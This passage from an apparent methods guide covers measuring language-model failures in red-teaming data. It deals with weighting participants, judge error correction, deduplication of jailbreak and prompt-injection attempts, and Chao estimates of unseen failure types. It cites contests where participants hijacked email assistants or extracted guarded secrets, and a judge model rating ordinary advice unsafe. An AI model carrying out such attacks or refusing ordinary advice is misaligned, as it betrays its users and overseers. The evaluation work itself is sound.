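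Analysts can't do even this much with many red-teaming collections, because they can't tell which group each participant belongs to. With the Anthropic collection, they can still use the anonymous participant numbers to keep the roughly 50 workers who made about 80% of the attacks from dominating the result. If, hypothetically, those 50 succeeded in 20% of their attacks and the other 274 in 10%, the success rate across all attacks would be 18%. Giving each worker equal weight would lower it to 11.5%.

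Both figures are correct, but neither describes ordinary users. The 18% is the chance that an attack drawn at random from the collection succeeded, and the 11.5% is the average worker's success rate. Weighting workers equally is better for claims about people like those in the crowd, although workers with only one or two attacks make the average noisy.

Weighting cannot supply information about requests that nobody made. Suppose a tenth of ordinary conversations involve a type of request that no participant tried, and the failure rate across the other nine-tenths, after ideal weighting by type of request, is 1%. The model may handle the untried requests perfectly or fail on all of them, so the overall rate could be anywhere from 0.9% to 10.9%. Adding participants would narrow that range only if some of them tried the missing requests. An analyst could assume that the model fails on those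 requests as often as on similar ones, but the estimate would then depend on that assumption.

Gaps of this kind are common. Weidinger and colleagues sorted conversations from three red-teaming collections into 20 topics, together with 3,165 real conversations that users had flagged because the model behaved in an undesirable way. Two topics, advice and recommendations, and image analysis and software, made up 44% of the flagged conversations. They accounted for about 1% or less of each red-teaming sample:

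| Sample | Conversations | Advice and recommendations | Image analysis and software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by real users | 3,165 | 954 | 426 |
| Anthropic | 3,767 | 20 | 1 |
| DEF CON | 3,883 | 16 | 11 |
| STAR | 3,976 | 52 | 0 |

The STAR sample has no conversations about image analysis and software, so there is nothing to weight. The Anthropic sample has one, which would need a weight of about 500 to match the topic's share of the flagged conversations. The verdict on that one conversation would then move the overall rate by 13 percentage points.

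The flagged conversations are not a sample of ordinary use, and a flag doesn't prove that anyone came to harm. Part of the gap also exists because STAR's software didn't let participants upload documents. But users were clearly running into problems in areas the red teams barely tested.

### The value of an unrepresentative crowd

*Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, which draws on 26 interviews and observation of three public events, argues that such events educate the public and bring in knowledge that developers lack. This case for broad participation does not depend on representative samples. At DEF CON, a community college student asked a model about her small home town in India and received only generalities. Most professional testers would have had no reason to look for this weakness, and her question suggests testing a whole class of requests about places with little written about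 them online.

Some interviewees were less convinced. One objected that organisers recruit people "off the street" without training and asked why anyone should trust the results. This is a reasonable objection to a failure rate, or to a claim that a model is safe because the crowd found little, but it has less force against a genuine transcript, which experts can check regardless of the participant's skill. Another interviewee, who audits algorithms, argued that experts are unlike the people who will use these systems. A student who had taken part in the DEF CON event worried that companies were using such events to harvest data from people who might not understand what they were giving away.

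People who build red-teaming datasets often use "representative" to mean varied. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 22 practitioners, 15 of them PhD students. One considered a dataset representative because it had examples from every category in a published list of risks. Others found that reused datasets were less varied than they looked. BeaverTails, a widely used collection, covers more than 100 harmful actions, but one practitioner said that most of its entries reword the same few. Practitioners who collected conversations from people said that variety came from the mix of participants and tasks. One of them, who had organised red-teaming challenges, said, "You can never say this is representative because it's kind of a moving target."

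The practitioners were describing coverage, meaning how many kinds of failure a collection includes. Statistical representativeness concerns proportions, and a collection can have one without the other. If a failure occurs once in 10,000 ordinary conversations, a random sample of 2,244 has about an 80% chance of containing no examples. A crowd looking for that failure may find it quickly, but the crowd's success rate would not show how common the failure is in ordinary use.

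Coverage also depends on whose risks the organisers consider, and Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found that practitioners often did not address "risk for whom". Their interviewees were mostly academics with public datasets, and only three worked in industry, so company teams may handle this differently. One team in the study, building a dataset about social stigmas, kept only those that looked reasonable to its members and to people living in the United States. For a chatbot with users in many countries, such a list would omit stigmas that matter outside the United States, and a larger crowd working from the same list would be unlikely to find them.

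## Deciding which conversations show a harm

Even a well-chosen set of conversations gives a wrong rate of harm if the labels are wrong. Most collections are too large for people to read in full. Analysts therefore write criteria for what counts as a harm, label a random sample by hand, measure how well the labellers agree, have a language model judge the rest, and correct the total for the model's mistakes.

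### Writing the criteria

Anthropic gave crowdworkers no guidelines on what counted as harm when it collected the "harmless" part of its Helpful and Harmless dataset, because it wanted varied conversations. The crowdworkers tried to draw harmful replies from a model and picked the more harmful of two candidates. This dataset is separate from the collection that Ganguli and colleagues gathered, and developers have used it to train more than 200 models.

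*Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr et al., 2024) audited the resulting dataset. Some crowdworkers had asked the model about violent crimes, and others had asked what it would write in alphabet soup or whether time flows only forward. The dataset doesn't record severity, so these conversations all count equally.

The auditors then labelled about 4,200 of the 42,000 replies that crowdworkers had preferred as less harmful. In 11.8% of them, the model refused or explained why the request was harmful. In 44.5%, it gave no usable answer, for instance by repeating the question. The remaining 43.7% were harmful, and crowdworkers had preferred them only because the alternative was worse. A crowdworker's preference for a reply therefore doesn't show that the reply was harmless. The auditors labelled each reply only once, so they could not measure agreement, and other labellers might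 have reached somewhat different percentages.

Good criteria settle borderline cases in advance, such as whether content has to work to count as harmful. GAO's investigators checked whether the attack plans they obtained were viable. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of automated judges, counted malicious code as harmful even if it would not run, because its labellers were assessing whether the model had complied. They used a five-point scale and treated everything from level 3 upwards as harmful, including incomplete answers with heavy caveats. Starting at level 4 would have lowered the success rates without any change in the models.

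### Labelling a sample by hand

The hand-labelled sample should come from the whole collection, including conversations that no judge has flagged. For *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people labelled only outputs that one automated judge had flagged, since nearly all the others were refusals. By the paper's counts, they found 1,437 of the 6,642 outputs harmful, or about 22% (the text swaps the harmful and harmless percentages). Most of the judge's flags therefore appear to have been false, but the sample can't show how many harms the judge missed.

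This choice also affects the paper's main finding, that safety judges do little better than chance. Four other judges averaged below 60% accuracy on outputs from the same labelled set. Because the set leaves out most plain refusals, which are easy to classify, the judges would probably be more accurate across all outputs. The result should still worry anyone who relies on a judge to separate real harms from convincing false alarms.

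At least two people should label the same conversations so that the analyst can measure agreement. Raw agreement is misleading when harms are rare, because two raters who each flagged 2% of conversations at random would still agree on 96% of them. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this by dividing the observed disagreement by the disagreement expected by chance and subtracting the result from 1. It ranges from 0 for chance agreement to 1 for perfect agreement, and falls below 0 when raters disagree more than chance would predict.

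Correcting for chance agreement can greatly lower a judge's measured consistency. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) reports on six model judges that rated about 350 replies in English and in five translations. On replies to requests for advice or decisions in areas such as finance, one judge's safety verdicts matched across languages 98.67% of the time, but its alpha was only 0.09. Alpha can also be low simply because one label is rare, so the paper reports both figures.

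The judges were generally more consistent on violence and crime than on advice. One of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, rated most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice at all. Clearer instructions might resolve this disagreement about the criteria.

High agreement among judges does not prove that their labels are right. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found some requests on which the judges were nearly unanimous but usually contradicted the human labels. Voting among several judges cannot remove a mistake they share.

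### When people disagree about the harm

Human raters may disagree because someone was careless, the instructions were unclear, or they hold different views of what is harmful. The usual three to five ratings per conversation are too few to tell these causes apart. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) used 123 raters in the United States, recruited for a balance of ages and ethnicities. Each rated the same 350 adversarial conversations on 16 safety questions. Removing 19 raters for poor work left 104 ratings per conversation.

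A safety expert had also labelled each conversation. The expert and the majority of the crowd disagreed on 34% of them. Of all conversations, only the expert labelled 30% unsafe, and only the crowd labelled 4% unsafe. The failure rate is therefore 26 percentage points higher with the expert's labels than with the crowd's.

Which labels to use depends on the claim an analyst is making. The experts write the rating guidelines, so their labels suit a claim that a model broke the developer's rules. The crowd's labels are better evidence of what users would find harmful. For contested harms, analysts should also report the spread of ratings, because a conversation gets the same majority label whether 53 of 104 raters found it unsafe or all 104 did.

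Agreement also varied between demographic groups. Latine raters agreed with one another most on one measure, and white raters on two others. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge they cannot fully separate sincere differences from error. For example, they treated giving every conversation the same label as a sign of poor work, but a rater might honestly have found nothing unsafe.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, argue that forcing raters to choose between yes and no hides real ambiguity. They recommend adding a "maybe" option for cases where both answers are reasonable, and collecting several ratings per item. In their simulations, a single rating led to a different decision than the full population of raters would have reached on 30% of items. In a separate test on toxic comments, the usual validation methods selected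 an LLM judge that performed up to 34% worse than the best alternative.

Model judges are a poor substitute for a varied group of raters. In *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), a study of image generators, a model's safety scores correlated at only 0.024 with the ratings of different demographic groups. Telling the model which group to represent raised the correlation to 0.23, which is still weak.

### Correcting the judge's total

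Once the analyst has decided whose labels count as the truth, two error rates describe the judge. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful conversations that the judge flags. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless conversations that it flags. If α is the true rate of harm, then

expected observed rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Suppose a collection has 10,000 conversations, 2% of them harmful, and the judge flags 90% of the harmful ones and 5% of the rest.

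| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Harmless | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

The raw rate is 6.7%, more than three times the true rate. The judge classifies 95% of the conversations correctly, yet 73% of those it flags are harmless, because harmless conversations far outnumber harmful ones. If the collection contained no harm, the judge would still flag about 5% of the conversations.

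Solving the equation for α gives the correction:

α = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In the example, this is (0.067 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or 2%. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapted it to model judges. If the observed rate is lower than the estimated FPR, the formula gives a negative number, which analysts report as zero.

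*A Coin Flip for Safety* uses a simpler correction, multiplying the raw rate by the share of alarms that are real. This gives 1.8% here because it removes the 490 false alarms but does not add back the 20 missed harms.

False alarms distort results more when a goal counts as met if the judge flags any one of many replies. If the judge's errors are independent and its false positive rate is 5%, the chance of at least one false alarm in 50 harmless replies is 92%. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an attack that relies on repeated attempts had the highest success rate before correction and the lowest afterwards.

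### How uncertainty about the judge widens the interval

Analysts have to estimate TPR and FPR from the hand-labelled sample. If both were known exactly, the corrected rate in the example would have a 95% margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points. Estimating them from 500 random hand labels raises the margin to about 2.3 points, so the interval runs from zero to 4.3%. Such a sample would contain only about ten harmful conversations from which to estimate TPR, but most of the added uncertainty comes from FPR, because it applies to the 98% of conversations that show no harm.

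Prediction-powered inference instead uses the same data to calculate how far the judge's rate exceeds the human rate in the hand-labelled sample, then subtracts that difference from the judge's rate on the full collection. If the judge flags 6.7% of both the sample and the full collection, and people find harm in 2% of the sample, the corrected estimate is 6.7% minus 4.7 points, which is again 2%. A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human rate in the sample and adjusts it using the judge's verdicts, giving them less weight when they are less informative.

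Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that prediction-powered inference is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen formula in large samples. Their variance formulas, together with the one from Lee and colleagues, give these approximate margins for the example:

| Method, with 500 random hand labels | 95% margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|
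| Rogan–Gladen formula | ±2.3 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±2.0 |
| Hand labels alone, without the judge | ±1.2 |
| PPI++ | ±1.1 |

For a harm this rare, the judge's 10,000 verdicts add almost nothing to the 500 hand labels, and two of the methods do worse than using the hand labels alone. The judge is more useful when harms are common. At a true rate of 50%, the Rogan–Gladen margin is about 2.9 points, compared with 4.4 for hand labels alone. A more accurate judge would also help. If its false positive rate were 0.5% instead of 5%, the Rogan–Gladen margin at a true rate of 2% would fall to about 0.9 points.

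Prediction-powered inference can go wrong when an analyst reuses hand labels from an earlier event. Suppose 20% of the earlier conversations were harmful and the judge's error rates have not changed. The judge would have flagged 22% of them, which is two points too many, and subtracting that excess from 6.7% gives 4.7% instead of 2%. The Rogan–Gladen formula would still give 2%. Lee and colleagues favour it for this reason, but it needs TPR and FPR to stay the same from one event to the next. When the analyst draws the sample to label at random from the collection itself, PPI++ is the better choice.

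Most versions of prediction-powered inference also assume that nobody used earlier results to choose which items to label, as *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out. Reviewers who concentrate on surprising verdicts break this assumption, so they need one of the newer methods that don't require it.

Sometimes an analyst only needs to know whether the failure rate is below a limit. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) convert the limit into the rate that the judge would report at that limit, then subtract a margin for uncertainty about both the sample and the judge. With the example's judge and 500 hand labels, a limit of 5% becomes a reported rate of 9.25%, and the margin lowers the cut-off to about 7.5%. The judge reported 6.7%, so the model passes, although it would fail if 6.7% were compared directly with the 5% limit.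 At a limit of 3%, the cut-off is about 5.9% and the model does not pass. It would have passed if the analyst had known the judge's error rates exactly.

### Using one judge to compare models

A judge can make two equally safe systems look different even if it is equally accurate on both. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems each have a true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on both, but it scores one at 60% and the other at 46%. These figures imply a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 30% on the first system, against 76% and 16% on the second. The judge's errors are mostly false alarms on the first system and mostly missed harms on the second.

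A model's writing style can cause such differences. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found in *Know Thy Judge* that changing only the style of outputs raised the share of harmful outputs that a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points. Chouldechova and colleagues also cite a study in which judges often mistook a distinctive safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for harm, but rarely made this error with other models.

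The correction can make a comparison worse if the analyst applies one pair of error rates to both models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this on two models' answers to exam questions with known answers. On biology questions, the gap between one judge's TPR and FPR was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. The formula divides by this gap, so at 0.09 an error of one percentage point in the observed rate becomes an error of about 11 points in the corrected rate. With shared error rates, one comparison favoured the wrong model with high confidence.

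Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each model and, where relevant, each attack method. This requires hand-labelling conversations from every model. Dziemian and colleagues analysed a contest with 13 models, where labelling 500 conversations per model would mean reading 6,500 conversations. Each model's sample might still contain only a few real harms.

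## Removing duplicates and estimating what was missed

A collection with accurate labels can still contain the same failure hundreds of times. If 5,000 conversations show a harm, the model may have thousands of separate faults, or it may have 20 that participants triggered repeatedly. To tell which, an analyst has to decide when two conversations show the same fault. The analyst can also use the pattern of repeats to estimate roughly how many kinds of failure nobody has found yet.

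### Why the same failure appears more than once

One person may submit the same attack many times. Dziemian and colleagues found five groups of nearly identical successful attacks that worked in at least three scenarios. In four of the groups, a single user had contributed every attack. The largest group contains 63 successes across 21 scenarios and nine models, so the template clearly works in many settings, but only one person is known to have come up with it. The researchers also noticed that a participant who always used one strategy could distort that strategy's success rate. They left the repeats in because they did not know the right way to remove them.

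Many people may also copy a shared prompt. *What Victims Take Away* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) measured this in Tensor Trust, an online game whose players guarded a virtual bank account with instructions to a language model and tried to break into other accounts. Players could read every attack on their own account. Within a week, they reused 10.0% of the attacks that had broken their defence, compared with 0.03% of similar attacks circulating at the time that had not reached them. In 23.2% of the successful hijacks analysed, the attacker had received the text before first using it. This figure excludes edited copies and anything players picked up outside the game. *Don't Listen To Me* (2024) found that 41 participants in the expert groups (95.3%) imitated existing jailbreak prompts to some degree.

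Finally, people who have not seen each other's work may find the same failure. Such rediscoveries are evidence about the model, because a fault that ten people found separately is probably easier to reach than one that a single person found. Software researchers have long used duplicate bug reports in this way. *Rediscovery Datasets* (2017) treats duplicate reports from projects such as Apache and Eclipse as rediscoveries, some of which arrived years after the first report. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), which covers the Chromium and Firefox browsers, found that some types of security hole were significantly more likely to be rediscovered than others. An analyst should therefore merge rediscoveries into one failure type but record how many people found it, because simply deleting them would hide the difference between a common fault and a one-off.

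To tell whether participants copied a prompt or came up with it independently, analysts need participant ID numbers, timestamps and some knowledge of what each participant could see. Tensor Trust's logs contain all of these, but most organisers can't see what participants share in private chats. The text itself can also help, because two people are unlikely to write the same 200-word prompt by chance but could easily both type "What is the capital of Australia?"

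### Four ways to match conversations

The simplest method is exact hashing, which turns each text into a short code that is always the same for identical texts. It removes a lot of material when participants retry the same text. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which 839 participants tried to hijack an AI email assistant. Their 461,640 submissions contained 208,095 unique prompts. Chen and colleagues reduced 563,349 Tensor Trust records to 271,378 distinct texts by also ignoring differences in capital letters and spacing. Exact copies are less common in some other collections. In *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), a set of malicious add-ons for AI agents, exact hashing removed 10.1% of 8,414 records, and ignoring small formatting differences merged 23 more.

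Exact hashing misses duplicates that differ by even one character. It can also merge too much, because the same prompt may fail against one model and succeed against another. Dziemian and colleagues therefore removed a repeat only if it targeted the same model and scenario. Even a single model can respond differently to the same prompt, so an analyst who merges ten identical attempts should record how many succeeded.

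To find near-duplicates, Chen and colleagues split each text into every run of five consecutive characters and compared texts by their Jaccard similarity, which is the number of runs two texts share divided by the number of different runs in the two together. "Capital" contains three such runs, and "capitals" has those three and one more, so their similarity is 3/4. Because 271,378 texts form about 37 billion pairs, the researchers estimated similarity with MinHash, which numbers all the possible runs at random and keeps the lowest number found in each text. The chance that two texts have the same lowest number equals their Jaccard similarity, so repeating the numbering many times and counting how often the lowest numbers match gives an estimate without comparing the texts in full.

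This method catches small edits but puts translations and paraphrases into separate families. It also merges attacks that use the same long template for different requests. For example, two 300-word prompts might differ only in the last sentence, which is a request for a false medical claim in one and for a slur in the other. Their texts overlap almost completely, even though the model's failures are unrelated.

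Clustering by meaning can catch paraphrases. Typically, a language model converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. A program then groups texts whose similarity exceeds a threshold. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) used 0.75 to merge descriptions of jailbreak tactics, and Dziemian and colleagues used 0.8 to link nearly identical attacks. Linking can create chains, in which A resembles B and B resembles C, so all three end up in one group even if A and C have little in common.

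The number of clusters also depends on the clustering method. Abdelnabi and colleagues grouped their unique prompts by the words they contained, using two methods. K-means produced 500 clusters, while HDBSCAN produced 198 and left 92,615 prompts (45%) outside any cluster. K-means requires the analyst to choose the number of clusters and assigns every prompt to one, so the 500 can't be read as the number of strategies in the data.

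Some analysts instead ask a language model whether two texts mean the same thing. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that the model can split one meaning into several clusters or merge different meanings into one. It cites audits in which accuracy was about 94% on short factual answers and the most common mistake was splitting wordy refusals into separate clusters. Red-teaming transcripts are longer and more varied, so accuracy on them is probably lower.

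All of these methods usually group prompts or replies, but the analyst wants to group faults. Software testers have the same problem with crashes, which they often fingerprint by the chain of functions running at the time. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) checked these fingerprints by running the crashing inputs on successive versions of a program to see which repair stopped which crash, and found that one bug had produced 362 different fingerprints. *FirmReBugger* (2026) points out that such shortcuts can also merge distinct bugs, so testers overlook real vulnerabilities. Checking faults against repairs is less clean for language models, because developers usually can't repair one fault and leave everything else unchanged.

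The remaining method is to have people read the transcripts and group them by failure type. In Mira's geography task, a reader would see that naming Sydney as the capital of Australia and Toronto as the capital of Canada are the same mistake, since each answer is the country's largest city. Giving the wrong length for a river is a different mistake. But readers are slow and make errors. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) cites a study in which taxonomic experts judging whether two pictures showed the same species of bumblebee were right only 60% of the time. As with harm labels, at least two people should group the same sample.

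Researchers often use programs for most of the work and draw up the final list themselves. To study strategies, Dziemian and colleagues used a model to write more than 150,000 descriptions of the tactics in the submissions. A program grouped these into nearly 1,000 clusters, and another model condensed them. The researchers then settled on 27 strategies by hand, though another team could reasonably have ended up with 15 or 60.

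### How 5,461 successes become 408

The 2024 SaTML competition shows how much the definition of a distinct attack can change a count. Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition*, report on a contest at an academic conference. Teams first wrote defences to stop a language model from revealing a secret, and then tried to extract the secrets behind other teams' defences. The organisers accepted 44 defences and recorded 137,063 chats by 65 attacking teams. They counted the chats in five ways (the percentages follow from their counts):

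| What counts as one | All | With at least one success | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chat | 137,063 | 5,461 | 4.0% |
| A distinct first message | 40,878 | 1,548 | 3.8% |
| A user attacking a particular defence | 1,800 | 747 | 41.5% |
| A team attacking a particular defence | 1,186 | 610 | 51.4% |
| A distinct opening of 20 characters | 6,402 | 408 | 6.4% |

The number of successes falls by more than 90% from the first row to the last, while the success rate varies between 4% and 51%. The rate is high for teams because they averaged about 116 chats against each defence they attacked and needed only one success.

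Each definition also merges or splits some chats wrongly. Counting first messages merges chats that later diverged, and about a third of the successful chats had more than one message from the attacker. It also treats two messages that differ only by a comma as distinct. The 20-character rule would merge any two chats that begin "Hello, can you help". Counting pairs of team and defence ignores the content, so a team that broke a defence in two unrelated ways counts once.

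The table also gives some indication of how reliably a first message led to success. Debenedetti and colleagues counted 1,548 distinct first messages in successful chats and 40,668 in unsuccessful ones, but only 40,878 overall, so 1,338 first messages, or 86% of those in successful chats, also appear in a chat that failed. The defences, the later messages and chance could all explain why the same first message had different outcomes. A few of these failures may also be labelling errors, since the organisers counted a chat as successful only if the team submitted the correct secret from it, and some teams extracted a secret without doing so.

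The 610 pairs are the most useful count for judging how easily attackers broke the defences. They broke all 44, and on average about 14 teams broke each one. If those teams worked separately, this is much better evidence of weakness than 5,461 successful chats, most of which could have come from a few persistent teams. But none of the five counts gives the number of failure types. Participants often guessed, correctly, that other teams' defences would resemble their own, so a handful of shared weaknesses may explain why all 44 could be broken.

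### Estimating the types nobody has found

Ecologists sampling insects in a rainforest face a similar problem, since they know they have missed some species but not how many. Böhme applied their methods to software testing. The central idea is that nearly all the information about unseen species comes from those seen only once or twice.

Suppose an analyst has sorted n successful conversations into S types. Of these, f₁ types appear exactly once and f₂ appear exactly twice. The Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed from wartime codebreaking, is

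chance that the next success is of a new type ≈ f₁ / n

To see why, we can set aside one conversation and check whether its type appears among the others. The type will be missing exactly when it appears only once in the whole collection. If we repeat this for each of the n conversations, the type will be missing f₁ times, so f₁/n estimates how often a new conversation would be of a type not yet seen.

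The Chao estimate concerns the number of types:

total number of types ≥ S + ((n − 1) / n) × f₁² / (2f₂)

The formula comes from the chances of seeing a type zero times, once or twice. For a type with probability p, these are (1 − p)ⁿ, np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ and ½n(n − 1)p²(1 − p)ⁿ⁻². The first equals (n − 1)/n times the square of the second, divided by twice the third. If all types are equally rare, the same relationship holds for the expected numbers of types seen zero times, once and twice. If their probabilities differ, the true number of unseen types is larger than the formula gives, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, so the result is a lower bound.

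Suppose 5,000 successful conversations fall into 120 types, of which 30 appear once and 12 appear twice. The chance that the next success will be a new type is 30/5,000, or 0.6%. The Chao estimate adds 30²/(2 × 12), or 37.5, unseen types, so at least about 158 types exist. The participants have therefore missed about a quarter of the types. Those types would account for very few of their successes, but they could still include a grave harm.

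Böhme also gives a formula for how many new types further testing should reveal. Here, another 5,000 successes should reveal about 21. Ecologists advise against extrapolating beyond double the original sample. The Chao estimate is of the total number of types, so it should not be used as a short-term forecast. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026), which applies these methods to a model's repeated answers to one question, notes that it overshoots when predicting what a few more answers will add.

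All these figures are uncertain. If 8 types had appeared twice instead of 12, the Chao estimate would be 176, and with 16 it would be 148. For the Good–Turing estimate, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) cites a guarantee that holds for any set of probabilities, provided the draws are independent. With 5,000 draws and 95% confidence, it allows an error of about 7.2 percentage points, so it shows only that the chance is below 7.8%. The usual large-sample approximation gives a smaller margin of about 0.3 points. But *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (2015) proves that no method can keep the error small relative to the true value for every possible set of probabilities. An analyst should be wary of treating 0.6% as meaningfully different from 0.3%.

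Labelling mistakes affect these estimates more than they affect an overall failure rate, because a false alarm often resembles nothing else in the collection and gets counted as its own type. If 10 of the 30 types seen once turn out to be harmless, the chance of a new type falls to 0.4% and the Chao estimate falls to 127. Checking those 30 conversations by hand takes little time and is worth doing.

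### Evidence from software testing

Böhme tried the estimates on a fuzzer, a program that feeds software large numbers of automatically generated inputs. In this case, a "species" is a path that an input takes through the code. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs to an image-processing library, 447 paths had appeared exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next input would reveal a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours, the estimate was below one in a million. A tester could use such estimates to decide when to stop. If no bug has been found so far, the estimate is also an upper limit on the chance that the next input exposes one, because any undiscovered bug must lie on a path that no input has taken.

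Crowdsourced software testing is closer to red teaming because people write the reports. In *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018), Wang, Yang and colleagues studied 218 tasks with 46,434 reports from a large Chinese platform. They kept duplicates and used the overlap between successive batches to estimate the total number of bugs. After 10% of the reports had arrived, their preferred method's median estimate was 29% too low. Halfway through, it was 4% too low, and from 60% onwards the median error was zero. Errors still varied between tasks, with a standard deviation of 19% at the halfway point.

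Wang and colleagues took the true total to be the number of bugs the crowd had reported by the end of the task, so their encouraging results show only that early overlap predicts how many more bugs the same crowd will find. Developers usually want to know how many bugs the crowd would never have found, which this test can't measure.

### Copying, learning and prizes

Both formulas assume that each success is an independent draw from a fixed set of types whose probabilities stay the same. Participants in red-teaming events break this assumption in several ways.

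Copying makes a collection look more complete than it is. Suppose 15 of the 30 types seen once had each been copied a few times. Then f₁ drops to 15, the chance of a new type falls to 0.3%, and the Chao estimate falls from 158 to 129, although nobody has discovered anything new. Tensor Trust suggests that this would happen often in an event where attacks are visible, since its players mostly copied attacks that had worked.

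An analyst can reduce the problem by counting finders instead of conversations. Then f₁ is the number of types that only one participant found, f₂ is the number that exactly two found, and n is the number of participants. Suppose that 200 participants produced the same 120 types, and that one person found each of 54 types and two people found each of 18. The Chao estimate becomes 120 + (199/200) × 54²/36, or about 201. This is higher than the earlier 158 because a type that one person triggered 50 times now counts as found only once. The analyst can also count people known to have copied from one another as a single finder.

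Participants learn during the event, which changes their chances of finding each problem. Böhme's fuzzer also learned, because it built new inputs from earlier ones that had revealed something. Its count of paths seemed to level off at about 3,000, then rose sharply after about six hours. At 12 hours, it had found 4,944 paths, and the Chao formula gave an estimated total of about 6,370. At 24 hours, the estimate had fallen to about 5,200, but by the end of the week the fuzzer had found 5,392. The estimate, which was supposed to be a lower bound, was therefore too high at first and then too low. Böhme found that such errors shrink as testing continues, but a prize contest may end long before they do. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, successes against several models sped up after 4,000 to 9,000 attempts, possibly because participants had found an effective strategy and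 reused it.

Prizes can push the estimates in either direction. If a contest rewards the number of successes, participants repeat whatever is easiest, so n grows and the chance of a new type appears to shrink. If a bounty pays only the first finder, others have no reason to report the same fault, so every type appears once and the Good–Turing estimate is 100% no matter how many people ran into each fault. In the second phase of *LLMail-Inject*, Abdelnabi and colleagues blocked close paraphrases of attacks from the first phase, which made the collection more varied but also removed many of the repeats that these estimates rely on.

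Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026) argue in *An Upper Bound on the Probability* that a developer of ordinary software can use f₁/n to estimate how likely a user is to meet an undiscovered defect, if the records show how many users met each known one. Automatic crash reports might meet this condition, but public bug archives don't, because most defects are filed once however many people encounter them.

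They describe f₁/n as an upper bound, but it is one only on average. In their simulation of 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, the estimate averaged 29.3% and the true figure 27.7%, but the estimate was below the true figure in 47% of runs. A developer who needs a safety margin has to add one for sampling error.

By their argument, the 0.6% in the example is the chance that the next successful attack is of a new type, given the same kind of participant and the same rules. It applies only to successful attacks because all 5,000 conversations are successful attacks. A sample of ordinary users would instead give the chance that the next user meets something new.

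### How finely to divide the types

Suppose the analyst sorts the same 5,000 conversations again, once into broad categories such as "false information" and once into very specific ones. The results might look like this:

| Division | Types found | Seen once | Seen twice | Chance the next is new | Estimated minimum total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 15 |
| Medium | 120 | 30 | 12 | 0.6% | 158 |
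| Fine | 2,400 | 1,900 | 300 | 38% | 8,417 |

By the broad division, testing is finished. By the fine one, it has barely begun. The conversations are the same in every row.

Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, found in real data that the estimated total depends on the threshold for merging duplicates. They used language models to generate 180 candidate short instructions for improving a prompt on each of five benchmarks, then estimated how many such instructions exist. When they merged only instructions with a word overlap of at least 0.5, nearly every one counted as a separate type, and the supply looked endless. When they lowered the threshold to 0.25, the same data gave estimates from about 191 to 550, depending on the benchmark.

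Even with the division fixed, the estimates were unstable. One benchmark's estimate was 337 when Spangher and colleagues pooled three runs, but leaving out one run at a time gave estimates from 159 to 498. The estimate was 1,061 when a stronger model generated the instructions. Red-teaming analysts can run the same check by leaving out one team, or the most active participants, and recalculating. If the estimate changes a lot, it mostly reflects who took part, and a more skilled crowd might find types that this one never would.

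How finely to divide failures into types depends on the purpose. A developer planning repairs might put two failures in the same type if one repair would probably fix both. A regulator checking a list of prohibited harms could use broader types. The analyst should choose the types before calculating the estimates, since it is easy to find a set that makes testing look complete.

It would help to plot how the number of types grows as more transcripts are read. According to *The Architecture of Errors* (2026), nobody had published such a curve for any classification of language-model failures. ErrorAtlas, for example, sorts more than 10,000 failures into 17 categories, but that total doesn't show whether the number of categories levelled off early or was still rising. Analysts can draw the curve from any collection they have already sorted, ideally at two levels of detail. They should average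 it over many random orderings, as Spangher and colleagues did, because logs tend to group similar attempts together. Shuffling smooths the curve but doesn't make copied attacks independent.

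## Counting failures and stating the uncertainty

After labelling the conversations and merging the repeats, an analyst has to choose a denominator to turn the failure count into a rate. The analyst also has to estimate how much chance could have affected that rate, and the number of conversations is a poor guide to this when a few people produced most of them.

### The unit of counting

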